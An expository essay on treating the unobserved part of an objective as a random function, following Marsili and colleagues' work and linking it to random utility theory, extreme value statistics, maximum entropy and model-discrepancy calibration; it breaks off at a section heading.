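# Known variables and unknown unknowns: treating the unobserved part of an objective as a random function

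## An objective of which only part is known

A cell, a brain, an economy or a trained neural network has far more interacting variables than anyone can measure. Every model of such a system includes a few of them and omits the rest, possibly including some that nobody suspects exist. Some statistical physicists have studied how much the omission matters when the system as a whole maximises something, such as a person's satisfaction or an organism's fitness. In *On sampling and modeling complex systems*, Marsili, Mastromatteo and Roudi (2013) split this quantity into a part the modeller knows and a part the modeller doesn't, and treat the unknown part as a random function. They ask when a model built on the known variables alone reproduces what the system does, and how much a set of observations can reveal about the quantity being maximised.

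Matteo Marsili, a physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste, later extended the idea to systems that learn, mainly in *The peculiar statistical mechanics of Optimal Learning Machines* (2019). Marsili and Roudi then published a long review, *Quantifying relevance in learning and inference* (2022).

### The variables and the objective

Let s be the n known variables, which the modeller observes, and t the m unknown variables, which also affect the objective but which the modeller does not observe. The size ratio r = m/n is the number of unknown variables per known one. In the basic model every variable is either +1 or −1. For a shopper, +1 in position i could mean that she bought good i, and −1 that she did not. With 20 known and 60 unknown variables, r is 3, s has about a million possible configurations, and each of these has about 10^18 possible completions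 t.

The objective function U(s,t) assigns a number to every complete configuration. By assumption, the system ends up in the configuration (s*, t*) that maximizes U, and the modeller sees only s*.

In the simplest example Marsili and colleagues give, a person decides which city to live in. The city is s, and an index of living standards may capture what the modeller knows about its attractions. But the person also cares about jobs, leisure and the company of particular people, which matter more to some people than to others. Economists had modelled the same decision long before. McFadden, in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, starts from a rational consumer who weighs the attributes of every available place and picks the one with the highest utility, the economist's word for the objective.

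A protein makes a less obvious case. It is a chain of amino acids that evolution has shaped for a function, for instance passing a signal across the membrane of a cell. Only some positions on the chain take a direct part in that function, perhaps by binding a molecule at a specific site, and these positions are s. The rest of the chain, t, may have evolved to cope with conditions in one particular kind of cell that have nothing to do with the signal. (Each position takes 21 values rather than two, a difference that the 2013 paper treats as inconsequential.)

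The last example is a word in a sentence. A writer picks the word s so that it and the surrounding words t together express a concept well.

Anyone who reads the sentence can see t, so "unknown" here means only "left out of the model". The same label covers variables that the modeller could have included, variables that no instrument can measure, and the "unknown unknowns" that nobody has thought of. The modeller also chooses which variables belong to s and which to t. When Marsili returns to proteins in 2019, s changes to the whole sequence of a protein domain (a section of the chain with its own function) and t to the other molecules in the cell.

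Most of what follows depends on the maximisation running over t as well as s. The person picks a job along with the city, evolution works on the whole chain, and the writer composes the neighbouring words too. Marsili's 2019 name for t, "the environment", is a little unfortunate, since most people think of an environment as something a system has to accept as given. Marsili and Roudi are more careful in their 2022 review, where they separate a cell's outside conditions, such as nutrients and toxins, from intermediate processes such as metabolism, protein synthesis and transport. The intermediate processes adjust together with gene expression, which is s, and they enter the maximisation as a "proximate environment". The outside conditions are not maximised over. They vary from one occasion to the next, which makes the objective vary too.

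### The known part and the unknown part

The known part of the objective is its expected value once s is fixed:

u(s) = E[U(s,t) | s]

The unknown part is whatever remains after subtracting it:

v(t|s) = U(s,t) − u(s)

The sum of u and v is U. For every s, the unknown part v averages to zero because u(s) already includes the average. Any objective can be split this way. Marsili and colleagues make a substantive assumption only when they treat v as a random function, on the ground that the modeller has no further information about it.

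A modeller who knows u and nothing else will predict the configuration that maximises u. Call it s₀, the model's prediction. The actual outcome s* comes from the joint maximum, which one can take in two stages:

max over s and t of U(s,t) = max over s of [ u(s) + max over t of v(t|s) ]

The known part does not depend on t, so it comes out of the inner maximum. The unknown variables therefore contribute the largest value of v at s to the outcome for s, while u was built from an average. This alone can make the outcome differ from the prediction.

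A toy example with two options, which is not from any of the papers, shows the gap. Suppose t has two possible values, which the modeller weights equally. Option A yields 5 whatever t is, while option B yields 0 for one value of t and 8 for the other. Averaging over t gives u(A) = 5 and u(B) = 4, so the model predicts A. The unknown part is zero for A, and −4 or +4 for B. A system that can set t chooses B, because with the better value of t it gets 4 + 4 = 8 from B, against 5 + 0 = 5 from A. A is like a town that is decent with any job, and B is like a city that is miserable with the wrong job and wonderful with the right one. People who choose job and city together move to B, even though A ranks first on an index of average satisfaction.

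The prediction fails here even though the modeller's average is correct. A would have been the correct prediction if t had been set at random after the system committed to an option, and if the system had maximised its average return.

In the example, v averages zero for both options, but it has no spread for A and a good deal for B. The definition doesn't require the unknown part to behave the same way at every s. In economics, *Dissecting the Random Component of Utility* reviews a considerable amount of empirical research on real choices and concludes that the random part of utility is unlikely to be independent of the systematic part, which is the economists' counterpart of u.

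### Where the average comes from

An expected value depends on weights, which are not a property of the system. Let w be the weight on the value of t that makes B worth 8 (again, this calculation comes from no paper). Then u(B) = 8w, and the unknown part for B is −8w or 8 − 8w. With w = 1/4 the known part of B is 2. With w = 3/4 it is 6, which exceeds the 5 of option A, so the prediction is now B. The prediction changes at w = 5/8. Changing w does not change U, and the system does B at every weight. A modeller who uses w = 3/4 therefore predicts correctly and one who uses w = 1/2 does not, though they disagree only about how to average over something neither observes.

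The 2013 paper gives two accounts of the average. For judging how well a model predicts, it is an expected value over a prior distribution, a set of probabilities that encodes the modeller's ignorance of how U depends on the unknown variables. For judging what one can learn from a sample, it is an average over experiments that share the same conditions as far as s is concerned. Even when u is measured through such experiments, it depends on the weights given to different values of t. Two laboratories may hold s at identical values but differ in room temperature or the animals' diet, so each will average over its own mix of t.

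In textbook choice theory, the split depends on the observer in much the same way. *Chapter 3 Utility-based Choice Theory* lists several sources of error in predicting choices from a fixed utility, one of which is that the analyst may have different or incomplete information about the alternatives compared with the person choosing. A better-informed analyst would move some of v into u.

The prediction would be right every time if the known part were the maximum of U over t instead of the average. But computing that maximum requires knowing how U depends on t, which the modeller is assumed not to know.

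The definition is slightly different for neural networks. The objective is the logarithm of a probability, and Marsili and Roudi take u(s) = log p(s), where p(s) is the probability that the trained network assigns to the internal state s. The unknown part is a sum of logarithms of conditional probabilities. This split follows from the product rule of probability, with no averaging, and the unknown part need not average zero. For example, if a state s occurs with only one value of t, the conditional probability is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If another state occurs with four equally likely values of t, the logarithm is log(1/4) for each. The two definitions of u can therefore rank the same states differently. Both give an objective of the form u(s) + v(t|s), and the later mathematics uses only that form and assumptions about how v is distributed.

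### Tails and entropy

Since the outcome depends on the largest value of v, what matters about the distribution of v is how often it produces large values. The tail of a distribution is the probability of exceeding some high level x. For the unknown part Marsili assumes a tail of the form

P(v ≥ x) = exp(−x^γ), for x ≥ 0

The tail exponent γ determines how fast large values become rare. At γ = 1 the tail is exponential, and each further unit of x divides the probability of exceeding x by about 2.7. At γ = 2 the tail falls off like a Gaussian. Below 1 the tail is heavy, and very large values occur with some regularity. All these distributions have the same probability of exceeding x = 1, about 37%, but the probabilities differ at larger x.

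| Tail exponent γ | Chance of exceeding 3 | Chance of exceeding 10 | Level exceeded about once in 1,000 draws | Level exceeded about once in 1,000,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 24 | 48 | 191 |
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 22,000 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 1 in 8,100 | 1 in 3 × 10^43 | 2.6 | 3.7 |

The last two columns matter most because a system with many unknown variables has a vast number of values of v to pick from. How much it gains from a larger selection depends almost entirely on γ. A thousandfold increase in the number of draws raises the best one by about one unit at γ = 2 and by more than 140 at γ = 1/2.

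As written, the formula makes v nonnegative, which conflicts with the definition of v as a remainder that averages zero. At γ = 1, for example, the average is 1. The conflict is harmless because the same constant appears at every s, and adding a constant to all the options does not change which is largest.

Marsili assumes that the known part has the same kind of tail as the unknown part, but with a different scale. The fraction of configurations s with u(s) above x is exp(−(x/Δ)^γ), where Δ is the relative strength of the known part when the scale of the unknown part is 1. With γ = 1 and Δ = 3, about 37% of configurations have a known part above 3, while a single value of v has about a 5% chance of exceeding 3. The outcome depends mostly on the known part when Δ is large and mostly on the unknown part when Δ is small.

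The other tool is entropy. A modeller who does not know v cannot be sure what s* will be and can at most assign a probability p(s) to each configuration. Entropy measures how widely those probabilities spread:

H[s] = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

With logarithms to base 2, entropy is measured in bits, where one bit is roughly the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question. If a person is certain to live in one particular city, the entropy is zero. If four cities are equally likely, it is 2 bits, and if their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, it is 1.75 bits.

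Marsili and colleagues explain bits through the search for one person, Mr X, in a population of M people. Without any clue, the search takes log₂ M bits, or one bit per yes-or-no question. If M is 1,024, that is 10 questions. If these people live in four cities of 512, 256, 128 and 128, someone who learns Mr X's city still needs 9, 8 or 7 questions, with an average of 8.25. Learning the city therefore saves 1.75 questions on average, which is the entropy of the city in bits. For n two-valued variables, the entropy lies between zero, when one configuration is certain, and n bits, when all 2^n are equally likely. Physicists mostly use natural logarithms and write the upper limit as n log 2.

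### Splitting the unknown part again

Nothing obliges a modeller to lump all the unknown variables together. Suppose there is a further group z beyond t. Marsili then writes

U(s,t,z) = u(s) + v(t|s) + y(z|t,s)

and defines each term as the best estimate of whatever the earlier terms have not yet covered. First comes u(s), the expected value of U given s alone. Next, v(t|s) is the correction to that estimate from also fixing t, and y(z|t,s) is the correction from fixing z as well. Further groups add further terms. A modeller who discovers a new variable can in this way keep the old u and carve a piece out of what used to be unknown.

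The order of the groups is a choice, as Marsili points out in a footnote. Bringing in z before t gives U = u(s) + w(z|s) + x(t|z,s), which has the same total but different terms. A small example, again not taken from any paper, shows the difference. With s fixed, t and z are each +1 or −1 with equal weight, and the part of U beyond u(s) is 2t + z + 3tz. If t comes first, v is 2t and y is z + 3tz. If z comes first, w is z and x is 2t + 3tz. The joint effect 3tz always goes to the last group because it averages to zero until both t and z are fixed. How much z matters therefore depends on the order, since its term can reach 4 when z comes last but never exceeds 1 when z comes first.

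Marsili uses this freedom to put the group with the smallest tail exponent first, and calls the variables with the smallest exponent the most relevant. He says in a footnote that this involves no loss of generality. That is less clear than he suggests, because reordering the groups changes the terms and may also change their tails.

In a layered network, the architecture supplies an order for the variables. Xie and Marsili (2021), in *A random energy approach to deep learning*, study deep belief networks, which are stacks of layers of two-valued units. Training adjusts the connections until a state drawn at the top layer, the deepest, and passed down through the others produces something like the training data at the bottom. Each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so the probability of the whole stack is a product of one factor for the top layer and one for each lower layer given the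 layer just above it. Taking minus the logarithm turns this product into a sum, which physicists treat as an energy, and the most probable configuration has the lowest energy. The sum has the form of the nested split, except that each term after the first involves only two adjacent layers, whereas y(z|t,s) may depend on everything before it.

### Whether the system maximises anything

This approach assumes that a system has an objective, and many complex systems may have none. A traffic jam, for example, has many interacting parts but doesn't maximise anything drivers want. Marsili and colleagues concede in their introduction that the assumption "may be debatable", though it is widely used for utility in economics and fitness in biology. They keep it because it lets them state their two questions precisely, which is convenient but doesn't show that cells or people behave this way.

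The evidence that people maximise a stable objective is mixed. The economists McFadden and Train note that economic theory often treats choices among separate alternatives as the result of consumers maximising utility and firms maximising profit. *Formal Choice Models of Informal Choices* (2012) describes how consumers in changing markets are likely to have poorly developed preferences and commonly rely on shortcuts, such as reasoning by analogy with products they know. Someone who chooses a city this way may not be maximising any stable U.

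Proteins raise a different difficulty, because the model applies to the best of all possible configurations and evolution has had no chance to try them all. One protein family in the 2013 paper has 112 positions after alignment, each with 21 possible values, which gives about 10^148 possible sequences. The paper's database holds 62,074 sequences. Natural selection can still find very good sequences, but the theory concerns the exact maximum.

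By itself, the claim that a system maximises something rules out nothing, because one can always invent a function that is largest at exactly what the system does. The claim has content only if we also require u to stay the same from one observation to the next and assume a definite distribution for v. In a footnote to their review, Marsili and Roudi make a related point about the proposal that reward maximisation is enough to account for intelligent behaviour. Even if that were true, they reply, in many interesting cases the reward function is unknown to begin with and is what one would like to learn from the data.

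Most of this objection does not apply to neural networks, because there the maximisation is part of the definition. For a given input, Marsili and Roudi define s* as the internal state whose joint probability with that input is highest under the trained network. They do not need to assume that training found the best possible network, or that the network pursues any goal.

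## What it means to treat the unknown part as random

The unknown part of an objective need not involve chance. For one person at one moment, every combination of city, job and friends may have a definite value, and v(t|s) is then an ordinary function that the modeller does not know. Drawing it from a probability distribution can express the modeller's ignorance, differences between people, changes in what a system is exposed to, or the idea that the system belongs to a large imaginary class. What a probability of 0.8 means depends on which of these is intended, even though the formulas look the same.

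### Four readings of "random"

Under the ignorance reading, there is a single function v, and the distribution describes what the modeller believes about it. If the prediction s₀ has a probability of 0.8, the modeller should regard it as four times as likely to be right as wrong. The system has only one best configuration and would reach it every time, so the 0.8 does not mean that the system would reach s₀ in 80% of trials. Marsili and colleagues use this reading when they define u as an expected value over a prior.

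The paper treats v as random in a different sense when it turns from prediction to data. In a sample of people, v is a different function for each person, because the same job in the same city suits one person and not another. The paper argues that an observer who cannot control the unknown variables has no reason to assume they affect every observation in the same way. Each data point therefore gets its own independent draw of v, and p(s) becomes a share of the population that one can check by counting.

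This use of counts assumes that everybody shares the same u, that everybody has the same number of unknown variables, and that each person's draw is independent of the others. Couples who move together violate the independence assumption, and proteins probably do too. Marsili treats each sequence in a protein database as the outcome of a separate maximisation with its own v, but closely related species have similar sequences partly because they inherited them from a common ancestor. Someone who counts these sequences as independent draws will mistake the effect of shared ancestry for evidence about u.

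In a trained network, the randomness can come from the input. The weights are fixed, so a given image determines the value of v for every pair of internal states s and t, and another image gives another function. Since the images come from an unknown distribution, v is literally a random function. Marsili and Roudi present this reading and the one about unknown unknowns as two interpretations of the same mathematical problem. An advantage of the input interpretation is that one can identify the source of the randomness, feed the network a whole dataset and tabulate the resulting states s*.

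It does not make the values of v independent of each other, which Xie and Marsili have to assume separately. In one of their networks, trained on images of handwritten digits, a layer of 25 two-valued units sits above a layer of 30. For this pair of layers v has 2^55 values (about 4 × 10^16), all of which depend on the same image. The images vary along only about 13 dimensions, according to an estimate they cite, so the values cannot be strictly independent. At best, independence is a good approximation for the largest values, which are the ones that matter.

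The last interpretation comes from physics. A heavy atomic nucleus has too many interacting particles for anyone to write down all the forces, let alone calculate the energy levels. In the 1950s Eugene Wigner replaced the unknown interactions with a matrix of random numbers and worked out the statistics of the gaps between neighbouring levels. Measurements on real nuclei later agreed well with these statistics, though the method cannot give the position of any particular level.

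Robert May did something similar for ecosystems in *Will a large complex system be stable?* (1972). He took S species, let each pair interact with probability C, and drew the interaction strengths at random with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each population on its own returns to equilibrium at rate 1. When S is large, the whole community almost certainly returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance if σ√(SC) is below 1, and almost certainly does not if it is above 1. With C = 0.1, the threshold for σ is about 0.32 for 100 species and 0.16 for 400. Many ecologists had expected richer communities to be more stable.

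Xie and Marsili cite Wigner and May as precedents. Such ensemble results hold for nearly all members of a class, so they apply to a real system only if it isn't one of the exceptions. Real ecosystems may well be exceptions, because species that destabilise a community tend to disappear from it. Marsili and colleagues themselves begin by saying that complex systems, unlike generic random ones, perform a specific function. Their model partly respects this distinction, because the landscape is random but the system picks the best point on it.

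### When typical behaviour describes a single system

Physicists call a quantity self-averaging if its variance across the ensemble, divided by the square of its mean, goes to zero as the system grows. A single large system then has almost exactly the average value, so an ensemble calculation describes it well. For example, this ratio falls as 1/N for the average of N independent draws with a nonzero mean.

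Other quantities keep varying from one draw of v to the next, however large the system is. Unless the known part dominates, two draws from the same distribution lead to different winning configurations s*. An ensemble calculation can therefore describe how widely the outcomes spread, but it does not determine which city a given person picks.

Even the spread of the outcome, measured by its entropy, is not always self-averaging. In an appendix to his 2019 paper, Marsili considers a known part that is itself drawn at random, with exponential tails (γ = 1). If its relative strength Δ is below 1, the outcome is spread over an enormous number of configurations, and large landscapes all have nearly the same entropy per variable. If Δ is above 1, a few configurations have most of the probability, and the entropy differs between landscapes, so the average does not describe any particular one.

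Marsili also computes the probability that two independent draws of the unknown part, on the same known landscape, lead to the same outcome. Averaged over landscapes, this probability is 1 − 1/Δ, which is 1/2 at Δ = 2. Its variance across landscapes, which his paper does not give, is (1/Δ)(1 − 1/Δ)/3, so the standard deviation at Δ = 2 is 0.29. Two draws may agree 20% of the time in one system and 80% in another, and this variation does not shrink as the systems grow.

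### Is the person random, or does the analyst lack information?

Long before 2013, psychologists and economists had to decide where the randomness in choice comes from. Louis Thurstone and Duncan Luce both treated the chooser as inherently unpredictable. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that an object produces a sensation that fluctuates from one occasion to the next, so the same person may judge the same two weights differently on different days. In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), Luce took the probabilities of choice as basic and assumed that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available.

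Charles Manski took the opposite view in *The Structure of Random Utility Models* (1977). In his account, the decision maker always picks the option with the highest utility, and the randomness comes from what the analyst doesn't know. The analyst may not observe some attributes of the options or some differences in taste, may measure the observed attributes with error, and may have to use proxies for the attributes that matter.

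Observing each person choose only once cannot distinguish these views. Suppose that 60% of a population picks A over B. If each person chooses A with probability 0.6, independently each time, they repeat their first choice with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If everyone is consistent and only the analyst lacks information, the repeat rate is 100% as long as nothing relevant has changed.

Marsili and colleagues agree with Manski, since their system always maximises. They note that the logit model, which economists derive from random utilities, has the same form as their own result. But their split between u and v does not cover everything on Manski's list. Unobserved attributes and tastes belong in v, but measurement errors and bad proxies distort u, which the theory assumes the modeller knows exactly. If an index of living standards overrates a city, it does so whatever job or friends a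 person has there, so the error does not average out over t.

### From no information to independent draws

In the 2013 paper, Marsili and colleagues argue that a modeller with no information about how the objective depends on the unknown variables should follow the maximum entropy principle, which means choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among those compatible with what one knows. According to a footnote, this leads to drawing the values of v independently from a single distribution, because assuming that the values depend on each other or have different distributions would require information the modeller doesn't have. They add that this is the most complex unknown part imaginable, because the number of parameters needed to describe it fully grows exponentially with the number of unknown variables.

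The starting assumption rarely holds for real modellers. Marsili and Roudi's review contains a counterexample, although they use it for another purpose. When two amino acids touch in a folded protein, a mutation in one usually has to be matched by a compensating mutation in the other, or the contact breaks. A biologist who knows this has some idea of which values of v go together, even if some of the positions involved are outside s. Similarly, people who model cities know that a person who hates long commutes in one city will probably hate them in the next. The assumption is more plausible for variables that nobody has thought of.

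Maximum entropy also needs more input than the argument supplies. A quantity with an unlimited range has no maximum-entropy distribution, since a wider distribution always has more entropy, so the modeller has to hold something fixed. Fixing the mean of a nonnegative quantity gives an exponential distribution, with γ = 1. Fixing the variance gives a Gaussian, with γ = 2, and fixing the average square root gives a tail that falls roughly like γ = 1/2. The tail exponent therefore depends on what the modeller holds fixed, and a modeller with no information has no reason to prefer one choice to another.

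This choice has large consequences. With 20 unknown variables, each configuration s has about a million values of v. The largest of these varies from one s to another, with a standard deviation of about 0.17 at γ = 2 and about 39 at γ = 1/2, by a calculation that is not in the papers. A difference of 5 in the known part therefore settles the choice between two options when γ = 2 but hardly matters when γ = 1/2. With 10 unknown variables instead of 20, the standard deviation at γ = 1/2 falls from 39 to 21. Marsili and colleagues need only finite moments to derive the general form of the probabilities for s, but how strongly those probabilities favour a high u still depends on γ and m, which can't be derived from ignorance of the unknown part.

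The step to independence is valid if the modeller already knows how each single value is distributed, because the joint entropy of several quantities is at most the sum of their separate entropies and equals that sum only when they are independent. The step fails if the modeller does not know the distribution. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportion, and a ball is drawn and replaced before a second draw. If all 101 possible proportions are equally likely, the first ball is red with probability 1/2, but after a red ball the second is red with probability 0.67, because the first draw was evidence about the mix. If the draws were independent with probability 1/2, that probability would stay the same even after a hundred reds in a row.

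The same applies to the values of v. A modeller who is unsure of the tail exponent and sees one very large value should expect more of them elsewhere. Uncertainty about the distribution therefore makes the values dependent, which contradicts the footnote. Independence requires the modeller to be certain of the distribution while knowing nothing else about the values.

### Can an unknown unknown have a distribution?

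In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight noted that people use "risk" sometimes for "a quantity susceptible of measurement" and sometimes for something distinctly not measurable. Glukhov (2024) quotes this passage in *Permutative redundancy and uncertainty of the objective in deep learning*. Economists now call the measurable kind "risk" and the other kind "Knightian uncertainty". Glukhov makes a related distinction in machine learning between known unknowns, which are statistical noise that more data can reduce, and unknown unknowns, which he thinks data alone cannot deal with. He also warns that in practice the uncertainty in an objective is not guaranteed to have a regular distribution.

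By Knight's standard, a v with an assumed distribution is a risk. The modeller may not be able to name the variables behind it, but has stated how often they produce large effects and even how many there are, which is a particularly odd thing to have to state about variables nobody has thought of. "Unknown unknowns" in the 2013 paper therefore describes the variables, while their combined effect is a known unknown. Whatever the assumed distribution gets wrong remains unknown in the stronger sense, such as a contaminated reagent that shifts the results for half of the configurations at once.

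People have long disagreed about whether to put probabilities on such things, and Daniel Ellsberg gave the best-known example in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow", which they know covers exactly 60 balls, than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first implies that black has a probability below 1/3, while the second implies that black is more probable than red, and so above 1/3. People seem to avoid bets whose odds they don't know, whether they are betting on black or against it.

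Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, usually reply that these preferences are a mistake. In each choice, a yellow ball pays the same under either bet, so the yellow balls should not influence the decision. Without them, the two choices are the same choice between red and black. A person also has to act somehow, and actions that are consistent with each other will look as though they came from some set of probabilities. On this view, a modeller who doesn't know the tail exponent should put a distribution on that too.

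The Bayesian reply is convincing as advice on how to act, but it is less helpful to a modeller who wants to know how often the model will be right. Suppose γ = 2 and γ = 1/2 seem equally likely, with 20 unknown variables as above. The best value of v then varies between options by 0.17 or by 39, and an average of the two describes a system that the modeller knows is not the real one. A modeller can consistently assign a probability of 0.8 to s₀ being correct and still find that it is wrong in half of all cases. It seems better to calculate the result separately for each plausible γ and m and check whether the prediction still holds, which is roughly what Ellsberg's cautious bettors would want.

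### Independent values or a smooth function

Statisticians who work with computer models met the same problem from another direction. A simulator of, say, the spread of radioactive material has parameters that one must tune to observations, and it remains imperfect even with the best settings. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), added a separate term for the imperfection:

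y(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here y is the measurement under conditions x, η is the simulator with parameters θ, and ε is measurement noise. The function δ, called the model discrepancy, is the systematic difference between the simulator and reality. O'Hagan's summary of the paper describes a test on data from a radiation release at Tomsk. *Calibration and Sensitivity*, a textbook chapter, calls the approach canonical.

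The discrepancy is also a random function, mainly in the sense that we don't know it. The documentation of mogp-emulator, a software package for this sort of analysis, treats the discrepancy as random because "we are uncertain" of its value. Its *Discussion* of the subject adds that there is no true value of the discrepancy, which is a simple stand-in for an extremely complicated difference. It advises modellers to decide beforehand whether they want to learn the realised values or the parameters of the distribution behind them. The same question applies to v.

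Unlike v, the discrepancy of Kennedy and O'Hagan varies smoothly. They model it as a Gaussian process, which is a random function whose values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. A covariance function determines how closely the values at two points agree, and nearer points normally agree more. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) gives two reasons for the choice. A smooth covariance function makes the random function smooth, which helps if the real discrepancy is smooth, and the calculations require relatively little computing. *Bayesian Calibration and Model Assessment of Cell Migration Dynamics* (2025) also introduces the Gaussian process as a convenient way to handle a general class of functions.

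If the values of v are drawn independently, changing one of the 60 unknown variables produces an unrelated value, and the values already observed give no information about the next one. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the system finds the maximum, because it could be sure of the best value only after trying all 10^18. If the function is smooth, the system can improve step by step.

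Smoothness also changes the results. A small calculation, again not from the papers, shows by how much. Let each of 60 unknown variables add or subtract its own amount, so that

v(t|s) = a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ + … + a₆₀t₆₀

and for each s draw the amounts a₁ to a₆₀ independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Every single value of v then has a Gaussian distribution with variance 60. Two values that differ in one unknown variable have a correlation of 0.97. Compare this with independent Gaussian draws of the same variance:

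| | Typical best value of v at a given s | Standard deviation of the best value between configurations s |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 68 | 1.1 |
| Sum of 60 separate effects | 48 | 4.7 |

In the smooth case, the known part has to overcome differences about four times as large, although no one could tell the two cases apart from single values. Marsili and colleagues say that their result extends to weakly dependent values, but a correlation of 0.97 is not weak.

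Marsili acknowledges that independent draws can be unrealistic for the known part of a learning machine, because similar objects should have similar energies and movement on a random landscape is extremely slow. He answers that his results need only the number of configurations at each level of u, which a smooth function can reproduce. Xie and Marsili defend their energy model in much the same way, after calling the assumption of random energies "questionable if taken too seriously". This defence is not enough for the unknown part, where the outcome depends on how the best values of v differ between cities, which in turn depends on how the values are correlated. If every city had exactly the same list of values of v, in any order, the best value would be the same everywhere and the unknown variables would never change the outcome.

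### When the discrepancy gets a careless prior

*Learning about physical parameters* (2014), by Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, gives a very simple example from the discrepancy literature of the effect a wrong assumption about the unknown part can have. A machine turns effort x into work. It delivers 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), but the model is a straight line, θx. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) restates these formulas. The true efficiency is 0.65, the slope of the curve at very small efforts. At higher efforts the machine loses some of the work, and the model has no term for this loss.

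Suppose first that the modeller ignores the discrepancy and fits the line to measurements between x = 0.2 and x = 4. Even without noise, least squares gives an efficiency of about 0.57 (calculated from the formulas, not taken from the paper). With more measurements, the error bar shrinks around 0.57 and soon excludes the true value. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan describe both the parameter estimate and the predictions as biased and over-confident.

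Adding a zero-mean Gaussian process discrepancy corrects the predictions within the range of the data, but it does not recover the efficiency, because the data constrain only the sum of the line and the discrepancy. An efficiency of 0.65 with a discrepancy that falls to −0.43 at x = 4 fits exactly as well as an efficiency of 0.57 with a smaller discrepancy, and a prior centred on zero favours the smaller discrepancy. In a talk on the same example, *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015), O'Hagan recalls that he and Kennedy introduced the discrepancy partly to guard against over-fitting θ.

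Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recover the true efficiency only with realistic prior information about the discrepancy. *Physical Parameter Calibration* points out that this information includes strong quantitative conditions on the discrepancy's derivatives, which are not easy to obtain. It proposes a method that can work with rougher, qualitative information. Work on alternatives continues, for example in *Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables* (2026).

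The known and unknown parts of an objective can trade off in the same way, because moving any amount from u to v leaves U unchanged. Marsili and colleagues rule this out by defining u as the average, which is good enough for prediction. But the best straight line for the machine is also a kind of average, and its slope of 0.57 does not correspond to any actual efficiency. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) warns against expecting parameters fitted in the presence of a discrepancy to have a physical interpretation, and the same warning applies to interpreting u as a mechanism.

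## From a random unknown part to probabilities for the known variables

Marsili and colleagues convert the random unknown part into a probability for every configuration s. They first find the best t for each s, then work out how much that best value varies between configurations, and finally add it to the known part u(s) and compare the totals. The result is a Gibbs distribution, in which the probability of s rises exponentially with u(s).

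### The best of 2^m draws

For a fixed s, the system has 2^m completions t to choose from, each with its own value of v. The largest of these values is at most x only if all of them are, so for independent draws with the tail introduced earlier

P(max over t of v(t|s) ≤ x) = (1 − exp(−x^γ))^(2^m)

The exponential case, γ = 1, is the easiest. Pruszczyk and Schehr (2026), in *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics*, work through it in their lecture notes. On average one draw in 2^m exceeds the level m log 2, so the largest value should lie near there. Writing x = m log 2 + z turns the right-hand side into

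(1 − exp(−z)/2^m)^(2^m), which approaches exp(−exp(−z)) as m grows

The limit no longer contains m. It is the Gumbel distribution, which has a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 1.28. The distribution is lopsided, so a random number η drawn from it exceeds 3 about 5% of the time but falls below −3 only about twice in a billion draws.

Other tail exponents reduce to this case, because if v has the assumed tail then v^γ is exponential. The largest v^γ is therefore about m log 2 + η, and the largest v is that quantity raised to the power 1/γ. When m log 2 is much larger than η, this is approximately

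max over t of v(t|s) ≈ a + η/β

with a = (m log 2)^(1/γ) and β = γ(m log 2)^(1−1/γ)

The constant a is the same for every s, so it cannot affect which s is best. The unknown variables therefore affect the choice of s only through Gumbel noise of size 1/β.

These are the formulas in Marsili's 2019 paper. The main text of the 2013 paper omits the factor γ from β. That version grows correctly with m but gives half the correct value at γ = 2. Although the constants in such limits are not unique, as *Large deviations of the maximum of independent and identically distributed random variables* (2015) notes, two valid choices must agree as m grows, so the missing factor is more than a difference in convention.

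### Comparing the totals

The system picks the s with the largest u(s) + η_s/β, where each s has its own independent η_s. This is also the s with the largest βu(s) + η_s, because multiplying by β does not change the order.

A change of variable gives the winning probabilities without any integrals. If η is Gumbel, exp(−η) has an exponential distribution, like the waiting time until a radioactive atom decays. The quantity exp(−βu(s) − η_s) is then a waiting time with rate exp(βu(s)), and the largest total corresponds to the shortest wait. When several atoms could decay, the chance that a particular one goes first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Hence

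p(s) = exp(βu(s)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(βu(s′)) over all configurations s′

Physicists call β the inverse temperature, although nothing here involves heat. At β = 0, all configurations are equally likely. As β grows without limit, the probability that the system ends up at s₀, the configuration with the highest known part, approaches 1.

Economists have used this formula, the logit model, since the 1970s. Marsili and colleagues credit Daniel McFadden with the step from Gumbel noise to the Gibbs form, in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). In an essay for Access Magazine, McFadden recalls looking for a practical way to use ideas from the psychologists Thurstone and Luce and the economist Marschak in empirical work. Rodríguez explains in his notes on the model that Luce's 1959 assumption about the odds between options leads to the same formula without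 any noise.

Economists assume the Gumbel distribution in their version, and *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* (2009) says that modellers choose it "essentially for reasons of analytical convenience". Marsili and colleagues justify it by noting that a person comparing cities also optimises over job, friends and flat within each city. The unobserved part of each city's value is therefore the best of many random draws, which approximately follows a Gumbel distribution.

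In the theory of Marsili and colleagues, the system optimises perfectly at every β, and a small β means that the variables outside the model had a large influence on the result. *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) instead describes the corresponding coefficient in the logit model as a measure of how "rational" people are with respect to what the analyst observes.

Maximizing entropy with the average of u fixed also leads to the Gibbs form. Marsili and colleagues find this agreement reassuring, but they point out that the maximum entropy principle cannot determine how β depends on the number of unknown variables. The derivation from extreme values gives that dependence.

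### Two states that differ by 0.2

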